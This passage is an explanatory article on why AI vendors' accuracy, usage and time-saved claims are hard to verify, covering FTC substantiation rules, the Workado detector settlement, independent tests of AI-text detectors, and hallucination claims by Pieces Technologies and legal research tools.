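# Overstated performance claims in AI product marketing: why accuracy figures, user counts and time-saved numbers are hard to verify

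## How a performance figure is made and what an outside reader cannot see

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products often make numerical claims about them, such as that a text detector is 99 per cent accurate, a chat assistant has millions of weekly users or a writing tool saves an hour a day. These figures appear on product pages, in press releases and in documents given to purchasing departments. Many buyers rely on them because they lack the staff and access to run their own tests. When outsiders test the figures, they confirm some and find that others are too high or measure something different from what the buyer assumed. For many figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether they are accurate.

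### Accuracy, usage and time saved

Accuracy is the share of all test items that a system gets right, so it depends on which items are in the test. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists several typical claims from sellers of AI-text detectors. Pangram reports 99.98 per cent accuracy on AI-generated text. Its competitor GPTZero claims an average of 99.76 per cent across four commercial domains, with a false positive rate (the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged) of 0.08 per cent. Pangram's accuracy figure, as worded, covers only AI-generated text. A detector that flagged every text would score 100 per cent on that measure, so the near-zero false positive rate that Pangram also reports matters as much as its accuracy figure.

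A usage claim, such as "50 million weekly users", gives a number of people or accounts. Weekly active users are usually those who used a product at least once in seven days, but the company decides what counts as a use and whether one person with two accounts counts twice.

Claims about time saved compare work done with the product and work done without it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined a document in which a company selling to US local governments reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Such a figure can come from a clock, a software log or users' own estimates of the time they saved.

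### From measurement to slogan

A hypothetical company makes software that reads customers' emails and forwards each one to the right department. In the first internal test, the engineers run it on 1,000 emails from an ordinary month, and it forwards 830 (83 per cent) correctly.

The engineers then find that two members of staff disagreed about the right department for 200 of the test emails. They reasonably drop these, because an item without an agreed answer is hard to score. The software had matched the original label on only 110 of the 200, so its score rises from 83 per cent to 90 per cent on the remaining 800. Customers will still receive such ambiguous emails. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that the designers of public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models) may also pick examples that favour certain systems, "intentionally or not". The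 choice of examples can have a large effect. A detector that the company Workado sold as 98 per cent accurate was about 53 per cent accurate outside academic writing, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Similarly, a survey of time saved that covers only people still using a tool after three months leaves out everyone who gave up on it.

Scoring rules can change a result more than the choice of test items does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored the same model output on a set of mathematics problems, changing only the filter that picks out the final answer. The score rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. This was a small exploratory check of one model on one task.

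Next, the marketing department asks for a comparator, the person, product or condition the software is measured against. Experienced clerks sort 91 per cent of the 800 emails correctly, and temporary staff in their first week manage 78 per cent. Either group is a defensible choice, and many customers do use temporary staff. The software gets 10 per cent wrong, slightly more than the clerks' 9 per cent but less than half the newcomers' 22 per cent, so the company picks the newcomers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, said in 2023 guidance on AI marketing that advertisers need "adequate proof" that an AI product does something better than a non-AI product, according to Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims*. The invented company has proof that its software makes fewer mistakes than temporary staff in their first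 week, which is a narrower claim than "better than manual sorting".

The engineers also try ten wordings of the instructions given to the software. The scores run from 88 to 92.6 per cent, with the middle near 90. The company reports the best score because the product will ship with that wording. The gain is partly real and partly luck, because a wording that happened to suit these 800 emails will probably suit the next 800 a little less well.

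Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 public benchmarks. They drew many smaller random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and compared the winner's score with the same model's score on the full test. After scaling the excess to the size of the full test, they estimated that top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, the correction lowers the score of two tied leaders from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the correction. The bias falls only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks.

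Choosing the best result can also inflate scores within a single company. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a consistent upward bias across 11 openly available models when developers tune a system and publish the best configuration's score. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tried about 40 plausible instructions per task on six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Most models' published scores were above the median for these instructions, but some were well below it, so a default instruction can also understate a product's performance. They point out that a developer can inflate a score unintentionally by reporting the result from the instruction that worked best during development.

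There is some evidence against deliberate gaming, at least among the largest developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks that leading AI companies report with their estimated ability on benchmarks those companies do not report. It found no statistically significant sign that developers optimise for the published tests or report scores strategically. This does not prove that the effect is zero, and the comparison covers general benchmarks, not vendors' private tests of their own products. Just as a company can report the best run of a test, it can report usage from its best period. A user count for the week after a launch, for example, may be accurate, but that week is unusual.

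Rounding adds less to the overstatement. The company rounds 92.6 per cent up to 93, and describes an error rate of 7.4 per cent, compared with the newcomers' 22 per cent, as "two-thirds fewer mistakes". Rounding does more harm near the top of the scale, because rounding 99.6 per cent to 100 hides every error.

The product page now reads "93% accurate, with two-thirds fewer mistakes than manual sorting". According to a footnote, the company tested 800 pre-screened emails and compared the software with temporary staff in their first week. A banner advertisement has no room for the footnote, and a salesperson who copies the claim onto a slide leaves it out. The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) warns that accurate information in the text may not correct a false headline, because "reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline". A reporter working from the press release then writes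 that AI sorts mail better than people do, and the company can quote the newspaper. In its 2023 guidance, the FTC wrote that "breathless media accounts don't help", but that the hype starts with the companies that develop and sell the products.

A customer who read the slogan would expect about 70 misdirected emails per thousand, but the first test, which used an ordinary month's email, found 170. No employee lied, and several of the decisions behind the slogan were good engineering.

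### What outsiders usually lack

To check the slogan, a reader would need the 800 emails, or at least the software's answer to each. Companies rarely release either. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model, a smaller version that is cheaper to run, performs as well as its original. The claims came from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None came with item-by-item outputs for the tasks it was based on, and five reported too little for any numerical assessment. Totals alone can hide differences between models. In a larger collection of public results, Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed and original models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of them the two models got different items right.

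Definitions and denominators are missing about as often. The denominator is the total from which a rate is calculated. Suppose the email software passes 300 of 1,000 emails to a human because it is unsure, and forwards 665 of the other 700 correctly. Its accuracy is 95 per cent of the emails it handled, but 66.5 per cent of all 1,000. A reader who sees only "95%" cannot tell which denominator the company used.

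Kuehnert and colleagues found that purchasers receive little performance information even when they ask for it. They studied 39 fact sheets completed by AI vendors. The fact sheet is a voluntary form with 23 open questions, used by a coalition of US state and local governments. In 21 of the 39, the vendor gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Others gave an overall figure without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so a purchaser could not rerun any of the tests or compare two products on the same one.

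Several vendors told the researchers that they left details out of their fact sheets because anything they write to a government agency may become public under records laws and reach their competitors. One described the company's methods as "our edge". Many vendors also build on another company's model and cannot see how it was made. A thin fact sheet is therefore weak evidence that a product is bad, but it doesn't help the buyer judge the product either.

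AI products change often, and the version a customer can try in September may not be the one the seller tested in March. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish test results without the seller's consent, so a customer who finds that a figure is wrong may be unable to warn other buyers. Database engineers call this term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published tests in the 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly.

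Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists four things a claim must specify before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. The list is meant for claims about how AI agents behave, such as "a person approves every external email". It also applies to performance figures with little change, if the scoring standard replaces the policy, and the claim "93% accurate" specifies none of the four.

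### Puffery and the duty to have evidence

US law does not require sellers to prove every boast. In its deception statement, the FTC says it will generally leave puffery alone, meaning vague or obviously exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. An objective claim is one that a test could confirm or refute. The fact sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues read contain both. A promise to "revolutionize government operations" is close to puffery, while a 70 to 90 per cent cut in report-writing time is an objective claim. Context can affect whether a phrase counts as puffery. When a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defence because the phrase added credence to grossly exaggerated claims about how the antenna compared with others.

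For objective claims the central rule is substantiation. The FTC (1984), in its policy statement on the subject, holds that an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a claim before it publishes the claim. An advertisement that refers to a level of proof, with words such as "tests prove", commits the seller to having at least that much. Where it refers to none, the agency weighs six factors:

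- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

An accuracy figure for a medical product would therefore normally need stronger support than one for an email sorter.

A seller who publishes a claim before testing it has broken the rule even if the test confirms the claim, although the FTC says that a complaint is often inappropriate in such a case. The rule does little to help outside readers directly, because it requires sellers to hold evidence but not to publish it. The FTC requests that evidence through nonpublic letters or formal demands.

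Business customers have the same protection. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at specialists by what those specialists know, so an engineer may be expected to understand a term that would mislead a layperson. But even an expert cannot see the seller's test data. The National Advertising Division (2025), a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, said in its decision on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that even sophisticated purchasers are "entitled to truthful and accurate messages", and that later explanations from a sales team cannot make up for a misleading advertisement. Many business buyers are not sophisticated. The FTC accused Air AI of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about likely earnings and of misrepresenting its services' performance, and the settlement bans the company from marketing business opportunities. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders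 requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over allegations that they deceived customers of an AI-powered marketing service. Both cases were settled, so no court made findings on the facts.

### Four classes of faulty claim

People often call any doubtful number false. That is usually more than the evidence supports, and it blurs four different faults.

| Class | The fault | How it would look for the email software |
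|---|---|---|
| False | The figure does not match the facts | The company's test gave 83 per cent on the 800 emails, and the advertisement gives 93 for the same test |
| Unsubstantiated | The seller lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim | The company advertised 93 per cent before it had tested anything |
| Misleading | The words are accurate, but a reasonable reader takes away something untrue | The software did score 93 per cent, on screened emails that the advertisement does not mention |
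| Uncheckable | Outsiders cannot obtain what they would need to decide | The company cites "internal testing" and releases nothing more |

A claim can belong to more than one class. An unsubstantiated figure may be true or false, and a misleading one may rest on careful tests of the wrong thing. The first three classes can each break US advertising law. An uncheckable claim is not an offence in itself, since the seller may hold excellent evidence in private. Besides "supported" and "contradicted", Zhao has a separate verdict of "undecidable" for such claims, and the auditor then names the missing record. Singh likewise calls none of the 16 audited claims false, only short of the evidence a reader would need. An uncheckable claim can change class later, when a regulator obtains the company's files or a customer publishes a test.

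## Workado: an AI-text detector sold as 98 per cent accurate

Workado, LLC, an Arizona company formerly named Content at Scale AI, sells software that helps marketers write with AI. Its AI Content Detector estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and until June 2024 the company advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that Workado lacked evidence for the figure, and the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Outsiders can check this case more fully than most because the developers of the underlying model had published their test results.

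### The advertisement and the model behind it

Customers pasted in a text, and the detector coloured each sentence green if the wording seemed human, or orange or red if it seemed artificial. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado offered limited use for free and, from September 2023 to August 2024, sold unlimited use for $49 a month. It aimed the product mainly at advertisers, marketers, students and other writers. It also advertised the detector as a way for customers to check their own AI-written copy and reword whatever sounded robotic.

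On its website in October 2023, Workado claimed 98.3 per cent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other systems. It said it had trained the detector on blog posts, essays, Wikipedia entries and articles. The company presented false positives as a strength, saying the detector was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

The FTC alleged that Workado had not trained the model. Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, had built it for their bachelor's thesis and posted it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They took RoBERTa, an openly available language model, and trained it further on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They named the model "RoBERTa-academic-detector".

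The model worked well on research abstracts. The students reported 98.2 per cent accuracy for it and 98.4 per cent for the best of their academic detectors, so Workado's 98.3 per cent was close to a genuine result. But the students had tested it on abstracts written by people and by a single AI system. Workado applied it to marketing copy, essays and web pages from at least four systems, and the FTC alleged that the company never tested it under those conditions.

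A detector of this type learns whatever statistical differences separate the two groups of text in its training set. ChatGPT's abstracts may differ from researchers' abstracts in sentence length or favourite words, but those differences may not exist between an advertisement by Claude and one by a copywriter. Scores can vary greatly with the kind of text. Another of the students' models, trained on both Wikipedia introductions and abstracts, scored 0.997 out of 1 on the Wikipedia texts but only 0.829 on the abstracts. The score combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are right. That model was available from the same page as the one Workado chose, and its training data came closer to Workado's description.

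### Where the 53 per cent comes from

The students also tested the academic detector on general text, and the FTC based its case on those results. At best, the detector correctly classified 74.5 per cent of a mix of human-written and AI-written texts. It identified 53.2 per cent of the AI-written ones.

In its press release, the FTC broadened the meaning of the 53.2 per cent figure by calling 53 per cent the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". The law firm Fisher Phillips and Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) repeated it in that sense. The agency also credited "independent testing", though the testers, who were independent of Workado, had developed the model themselves.

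If the 74.5 per cent overall accuracy and the 53.2 per cent accuracy on AI-written text come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the detector must have correctly identified about 95.8 per cent of the human texts. This is an estimate, because the FTC does not give the mix. At that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 4 in 100 human texts, whereas a coin would flag 50. Chris Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, nevertheless said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". In its complaint, the FTC makes that comparison only for AI-written text, where it is fair. A marketer who checked AI-written copy with the detector would have been wrongly told it was human nearly half the time.

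In the complaint's single count, the agency alleges that the 98 per cent claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated" when Workado made it. The agency therefore does not have to choose among these faults. Lack of substantiation is the best documented, because Workado had no test of its own and the published results for general text were far below 98 per cent.

### How often a flag is right

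Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, with a detector that is 98 per cent accurate on both kinds. It correctly flags 98 AI-written essays and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 human ones, so about 84 per cent of its flags are right. At 53 per cent accuracy on both kinds, it flags 53 essays correctly and 423 wrongly, so only about 11 per cent of its flags are right. Human essays are nine times as common, so the same error rate produces nine times as many mistakes on them.

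Real detectors are rarely as accurate on human-written text as on AI-written text. On abstracts, the students' model caught 99.7 per cent of AI-written texts, and their other published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.3 per cent of human-written ones. The table applies those rates, and the estimate for general text, to the same 1,000 essays.

| Detector | AI-written essays flagged (of 100) | Human essays flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
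|---|---|---|---|
| 98 per cent accurate on both kinds | 98 | 18 | 84% |
| 53 per cent accurate on both kinds | 53 | 423 | 11% |
| Students' model, at its rates on abstracts | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| Students' model, at its estimated rates on general text | 53 | 38 | 58% |

A single accuracy figure does not show how many of the errors are missed AI essays and how many are human essays wrongly flagged. A detector that gets 98 per cent of these 1,000 essays right makes 20 errors. If all 20 are missed AI essays, every essay it flags is AI-written, but if all 20 are human essays, 20 students face a false accusation. A program that never flags anything would be 90 per cent accurate on this set.

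The share of essays that are AI-written, called the base rate, matters as much. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, the detector with 98 per cent accuracy on both AI-written and human-written essays flags about 10 correctly and 20 wrongly, so two flags in three are false. A buyer would not see this in the results of a test with equal numbers of each kind.

People can lose work when detectors wrongly flag their writing as AI-generated. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that a prospective client wrote to her after several detectors flagged a sample she had written herself. Nobody can prove from the text alone that a person wrote it, so writers in this position can offer little beyond their word and their drafts.

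### The final order and what it left out

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 applies to any Workado product that detects AI-generated content, including images. Workado may not make claims about such a product's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes them. This is the general substantiation rule, but each violation of the order can carry a penalty of up to $53,088.

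The company must also keep the records behind any claim, which the FTC can demand to see but customers cannot. These include the test data, the steps it took to keep training texts out of the test, its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected use, and any statistical analysis, such as tables that count right and wrong answers for each kind of text. Such records would have exposed both weaknesses of the 98 per cent claim.

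Workado had 180 days to email its existing subscribers, using wording the FTC prescribed. People who used only the free version don't get the email. It says that the company claimed 98 per cent accuracy and that, according to the FTC, it had no proof. It doesn't mention the 74.5 or 53.2 per cent figures, or explain that the model was trained on research abstracts.

The settlement has no monetary component, as Crowell & Moring point out, so a customer who paid nearly $600 to subscribe for the whole year gets no refund from it. It also does not require Workado to publish its evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement to post a description of that evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim, but neither the version proposed in April (the FTC's *Decision and Order*, 2025) nor the final order contains it.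 Both orders still refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", which suggests that the agency removed it from an earlier draft.

Two organisations commented on the proposal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, argued that ordinary consumers cannot test such claims themselves. EPIC (2025) therefore asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's algorithms, and to declare the company's conduct unfair as well as deceptive. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted outside testing, and asked that Workado be required to disclose the detector's performance on its website, tell customers that they could cancel, and report on how it handles the data they submit.

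The FTC declined every suggestion. It replied that evidence for a claim "may include independent testing" but that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct. The agency's position on testing was reasonable, because people outside Workado had already tested this model and published the results. The company's fault was to quote the result for abstracts as if it covered all text. Requiring the company to state publicly which texts a figure comes from would have addressed that directly, and the FTC gave no reason in its replies for leaving this out. The commissioners approved the order 3–0.

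The remedy came slowly. The FTC dates the advertisements from at least November 2022, but the 98.3 per cent claim is probably younger. Its wording mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the edit history of the model's page, andreas122001's *roberta-academic-detector* (2023), has entries from May of that year. The final order came more than 22 months after the October 2023 screenshots in the complaint, and 14 months after Workado stopped running the advertisements. Workado then had until February 2026 to email existing subscribers. The FTC can also set aside such orders, as it did in December 2025 with one against Rytr, another AI company, according to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026).

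### Independent tests of current detectors

Leading detectors now perform much better than Workado's, and their makers claim higher accuracy than Workado did. Pangram advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy" on its home page, *AI Detector*, and says third parties have verified its results. GPTZero claims to catch 99.6 per cent of AI text, with a false positive rate of 0.08 per cent. In *AI Studies*, Originality.ai lists accuracy of about 99 per cent for several versions of its detector, with false positive rates between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent.

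Pangram can reasonably cite outside evidence. Jabarian and Imas (2025), who declared no conflicts of interest, compared four detectors at the University of Chicago in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They used 1,992 passages in six genres, including news, novels and résumés, and paired human texts with texts from four AI models. On medium-length and long passages, Pangram almost never flagged human text as AI or missed AI text. An openly available detector based on RoBERTa wrongly flagged roughly 30 to 78 per cent of human texts as AI, according to the university's summary, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

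The researchers also capped false positives at 0.5 per cent and measured how much AI text each detector still caught. Pangram remained effective, but the performance of GPTZero and Originality.ai fell sharply. That drop is hard to reconcile with claims of both 99 per cent accuracy and very few false positives, although later versions may do better.

Other tests support Pangram's low false positive rate. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published in PNAS between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram flagged one, or 0.02 per cent, with an upper uncertainty bound of 0.11 per cent. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found no false flags by Pangram or GPTZero among 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found none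 among 200 human texts, and both detectors caught all 200 AI-written texts. The two smaller samples are consistent with GPTZero's 0.08 per cent but cannot confirm it, because a detector that wrongly flags 1 text in 200 has a fair chance of making no errors on either sample.

These tests rely on old, published writing, since researchers can be confident that a person wrote a text only if it predates ChatGPT. Detector companies can train on the same writing, which may make their products look more accurate than they are. Published abstracts have also been edited. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors flagged non-native English writers more often. Do (2026) raises the same concern in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, citing a test of seven detectors on 91 essays. A rate of 1 in 5,000 for journal abstracts may not hold for students writing in a second language.

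Flag rates are higher for recent writing, but they are harder to interpret. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9 per cent. The paper contrasts this with the vendors' claimed false-positive rates of less than 1 per cent, but nobody knows how many of the abstracts were written with AI. In political science and theology, Pangram flagged 25.3 per cent of the recent abstracts and none of the 152 older ones. If the style of those fields were triggering the detector, it should have flagged some of the older abstracts too, so AI use is the likelier explanation for most of these flags.

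Claims about overall accuracy hold up less well, because they also depend on how much AI text a detector catches. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba to reduce PNAS abstracts to key points and expand those points back into abstracts. Pangram labelled 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, and 79.8 per cent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. On an even mix of human abstracts and rewrites, its accuracy would be about 97 per cent for GPT-5 and 60 per cent for Muse-Glimmer. In the example of 1,000 essays, Pangram would catch only about 20 of 100 essays that Muse-Glimmer had rewritten, so a pass would be very weak evidence that a person wrote the essay. A university could still put considerable trust in a flag, because nearly all of them would be right.

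Text that AI rewords is harder to detect than text it composes from scratch. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts produced by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini wrote new abstracts for the older articles, Pangram missed 2.6 per cent of them and GPTZero missed 15.7 per cent. When Gemini only reworded the existing abstracts, Pangram missed 35.6 per cent and GPTZero missed 62.4 per cent. GPTZero fell short of its claimed 99.6 per cent detection rate on both tasks.

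Accuracy can also fall sharply when a new model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on its next one. Most detectors caught at least 85 per cent of the new model's rewrites, but the share fell to 26.6 per cent for GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9 per cent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged about 1 per cent but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

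False positive rates also depend on which verdicts count as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero both have a "mixed" label for texts that seem partly AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when mixed and low-confidence verdicts also counted, and Pangram's rose considerably when mixed verdicts were included.

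The two products can also contradict each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written and half human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, counting GPTZero's mixed verdicts as AI. At least one detector was wrong in each of these cases, so at least one made 59 or more errors, which limits its accuracy on this sample to 94.1 per cent.

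The independent evidence supports Pangram's near-zero false positive rate, at least for published writing, but not an accuracy of 99.9 per cent on every kind of AI text. These results also go out of date quickly. On 30 September 2026, shortly before Nakajima and Mizuno published, Pangram retired the version they had tested.

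## Hospital and legal software sold as almost free of invented answers

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, makes software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment for the staff who care for them. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that an AI system has made up or that its source does not support. Some sellers of AI tools for legal research went further and said their products avoided hallucinations altogether.

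### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in a press release that its software had written more than 1 million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients within seven months of going live. It reported a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000. It later advertised a limit a hundred times lower. The product may have improved, or the company may have checked more summaries or counted fewer mistakes as severe. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also mentions a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent, which is the later limit written as a percentage. A hospital would need to know whether "critical" and "severe" mean the same thing.

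Ken Paxton, the Texas Attorney General, investigated the claims and announced a settlement in September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals had given Pieces patient data in real time. Paxton first said that the company had made "deceptive claims" about accuracy, then wrote more cautiously that its metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". Texas Scorecard, a news site, dropped the "likely" and reported that the investigation had found the number inaccurate. Paxton's press release gives no measured error rate to compare with the advertised one, so outsiders cannot tell how far off it was.

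Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the agreement was not a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive. The company said it had signed "in good faith" to advance a discussion about oversight of clinical AI. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that the company also objected to how Paxton had presented the agreement, complaining in part that the document contains no overt mention of risks from its products.

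Under the agreement, Pieces must disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and make sure hospital staff understand how much to rely on them. When it advertises a metric, it must also define the metric and explain the calculation. The FTC's order against Workado does not require the company to give the public such definitions or explanations.

The claim that Paxton quotes, "<1 per 100,000", has no unit. If the unit is summaries, the risk to a patient is higher than it looks. The 2023 figures work out at about 14 summaries per patient, so one severe error in 100,000 summaries would affect about 1 patient in 7,200.

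### How many summaries someone must check

It takes a very large sample to show that an error is this rare. If 1 in 100,000 summaries contained a severe hallucination, a random sample of 300,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none (0.99999 to the power 300,000). A company that checks that many and finds none can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

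By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, dividing 3 by the claimed rate of severe errors gives the approximate number of answers reviewers must check, without finding a severe error, to support the claim. If they find one, the company needs a larger sample.

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed for "less than 1 in 1,000" | Summaries needed for "less than 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
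| 1 | 4,700 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |

A sample of 3,000 summaries with no severe errors would support the company's 2023 claim but would be almost no evidence for the later one. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, ten times the advertised limit, reviewers would still find no severe errors in 3,000 summaries about 74 per cent of the time. The later claim would also be hard to prove if it were true. At a true rate of 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, a sample of 300,000 would contain at least one severe error about 78 per cent of the time, and the company would then have to check more summaries.

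Pieces had enough summaries to draw a sample of 300,000. It had reported more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare. Checking the sample would be harder, because a physician who took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

The company uses AI to reduce that work. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that its system picks summaries at random and that an "adversarial AI" compares them with the medical records. The AI flags any summary that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician then reviews and corrects it. This is a sensible way to find errors, but a severe error that the AI misses does not reach the physician and is not counted. If the AI catches 80 per cent of severe errors, the company needs about 375,000 summaries with no severe errors found, or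 600,000 if it catches half. The company could estimate the catch rate by planting errors in summaries, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Who decides what is severe

The company runs the process that the spokesperson described, in which a physician assesses whether a flagged error is severe. Physicians could reasonably disagree. If a summary lists a blood thinner that the patient has never taken, one reviewer might call the error severe because a surgeon could postpone an urgent operation. Another might not, because a nurse would notice the difference from the ward's separate medication list.

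At such low rates, a few of these judgements can decide whether the claim is true. If 300,000 summaries contain 300 invented statements about medicines and the reviewers call two of them severe, the rate is 1 in 150,000 and the advertisement is correct. If they call 30 of the same 300 statements severe, the rate is 1 in 10,000 and the advertisement is wrong.

A rate for severe errors also leaves out less serious ones. To decide how carefully its staff should read the summaries, a hospital needs to know how many contain any invented statement. It also needs the written rule that separates severe errors from minor ones, with examples of each. Ideally, physicians the company does not pay would apply the rule to the same sample.

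### Legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

Courts have punished some lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT made up, so lawyers have good reason to want software that doesn't invent things. Casetext, a legal software company, said that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and bought Casetext for $650 million, said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, and one of its executives put them at "nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that none of the three companies had provided clear evidence for these statements. Even a test that finds no hallucinations can't prove that the rate is exactly zero, although finding one would disprove it.

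The companies were confident because their software used retrieval-augmented generation. It first searches a database for documents relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model to use in writing the answer. This should reduce invented answers, but the search can find the wrong document, or the model can misread a relevant one. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real opinion written by a different judge.

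The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, assembled 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation
- 70 on law that differs between courts or has changed over time
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise, such as the idea that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing light that would otherwise reach solar panels

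The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not choose only questions the products got wrong. They pasted each question into the products by hand, partly because LexisNexis's terms forbid automated access, and graded every response themselves.

They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. A response was accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources, and incomplete if it failed to answer or gave a correct answer without citing a source for its key points.

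| Product (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, chance could move the 17 per cent figures by about 5 percentage points either way and the 33 per cent figure by about 6 or 7, so the rates for all three products would still be far above zero.

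Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate in the table, 17 per cent, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. If incomplete responses are left out, about 45 per cent of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI and 44 per cent for Westlaw's tool. Its seller could have advertised either 17 or 45 per cent from the same test.

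Answer length also affects the hallucination rate, because a single false statement makes the whole response count as a hallucination. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If every word carried the same risk of error, answers as long as Westlaw's would raise the Lexis+ AI rate from 17 to about 26 per cent. Length may therefore explain about half of the gap between the two products' rates.

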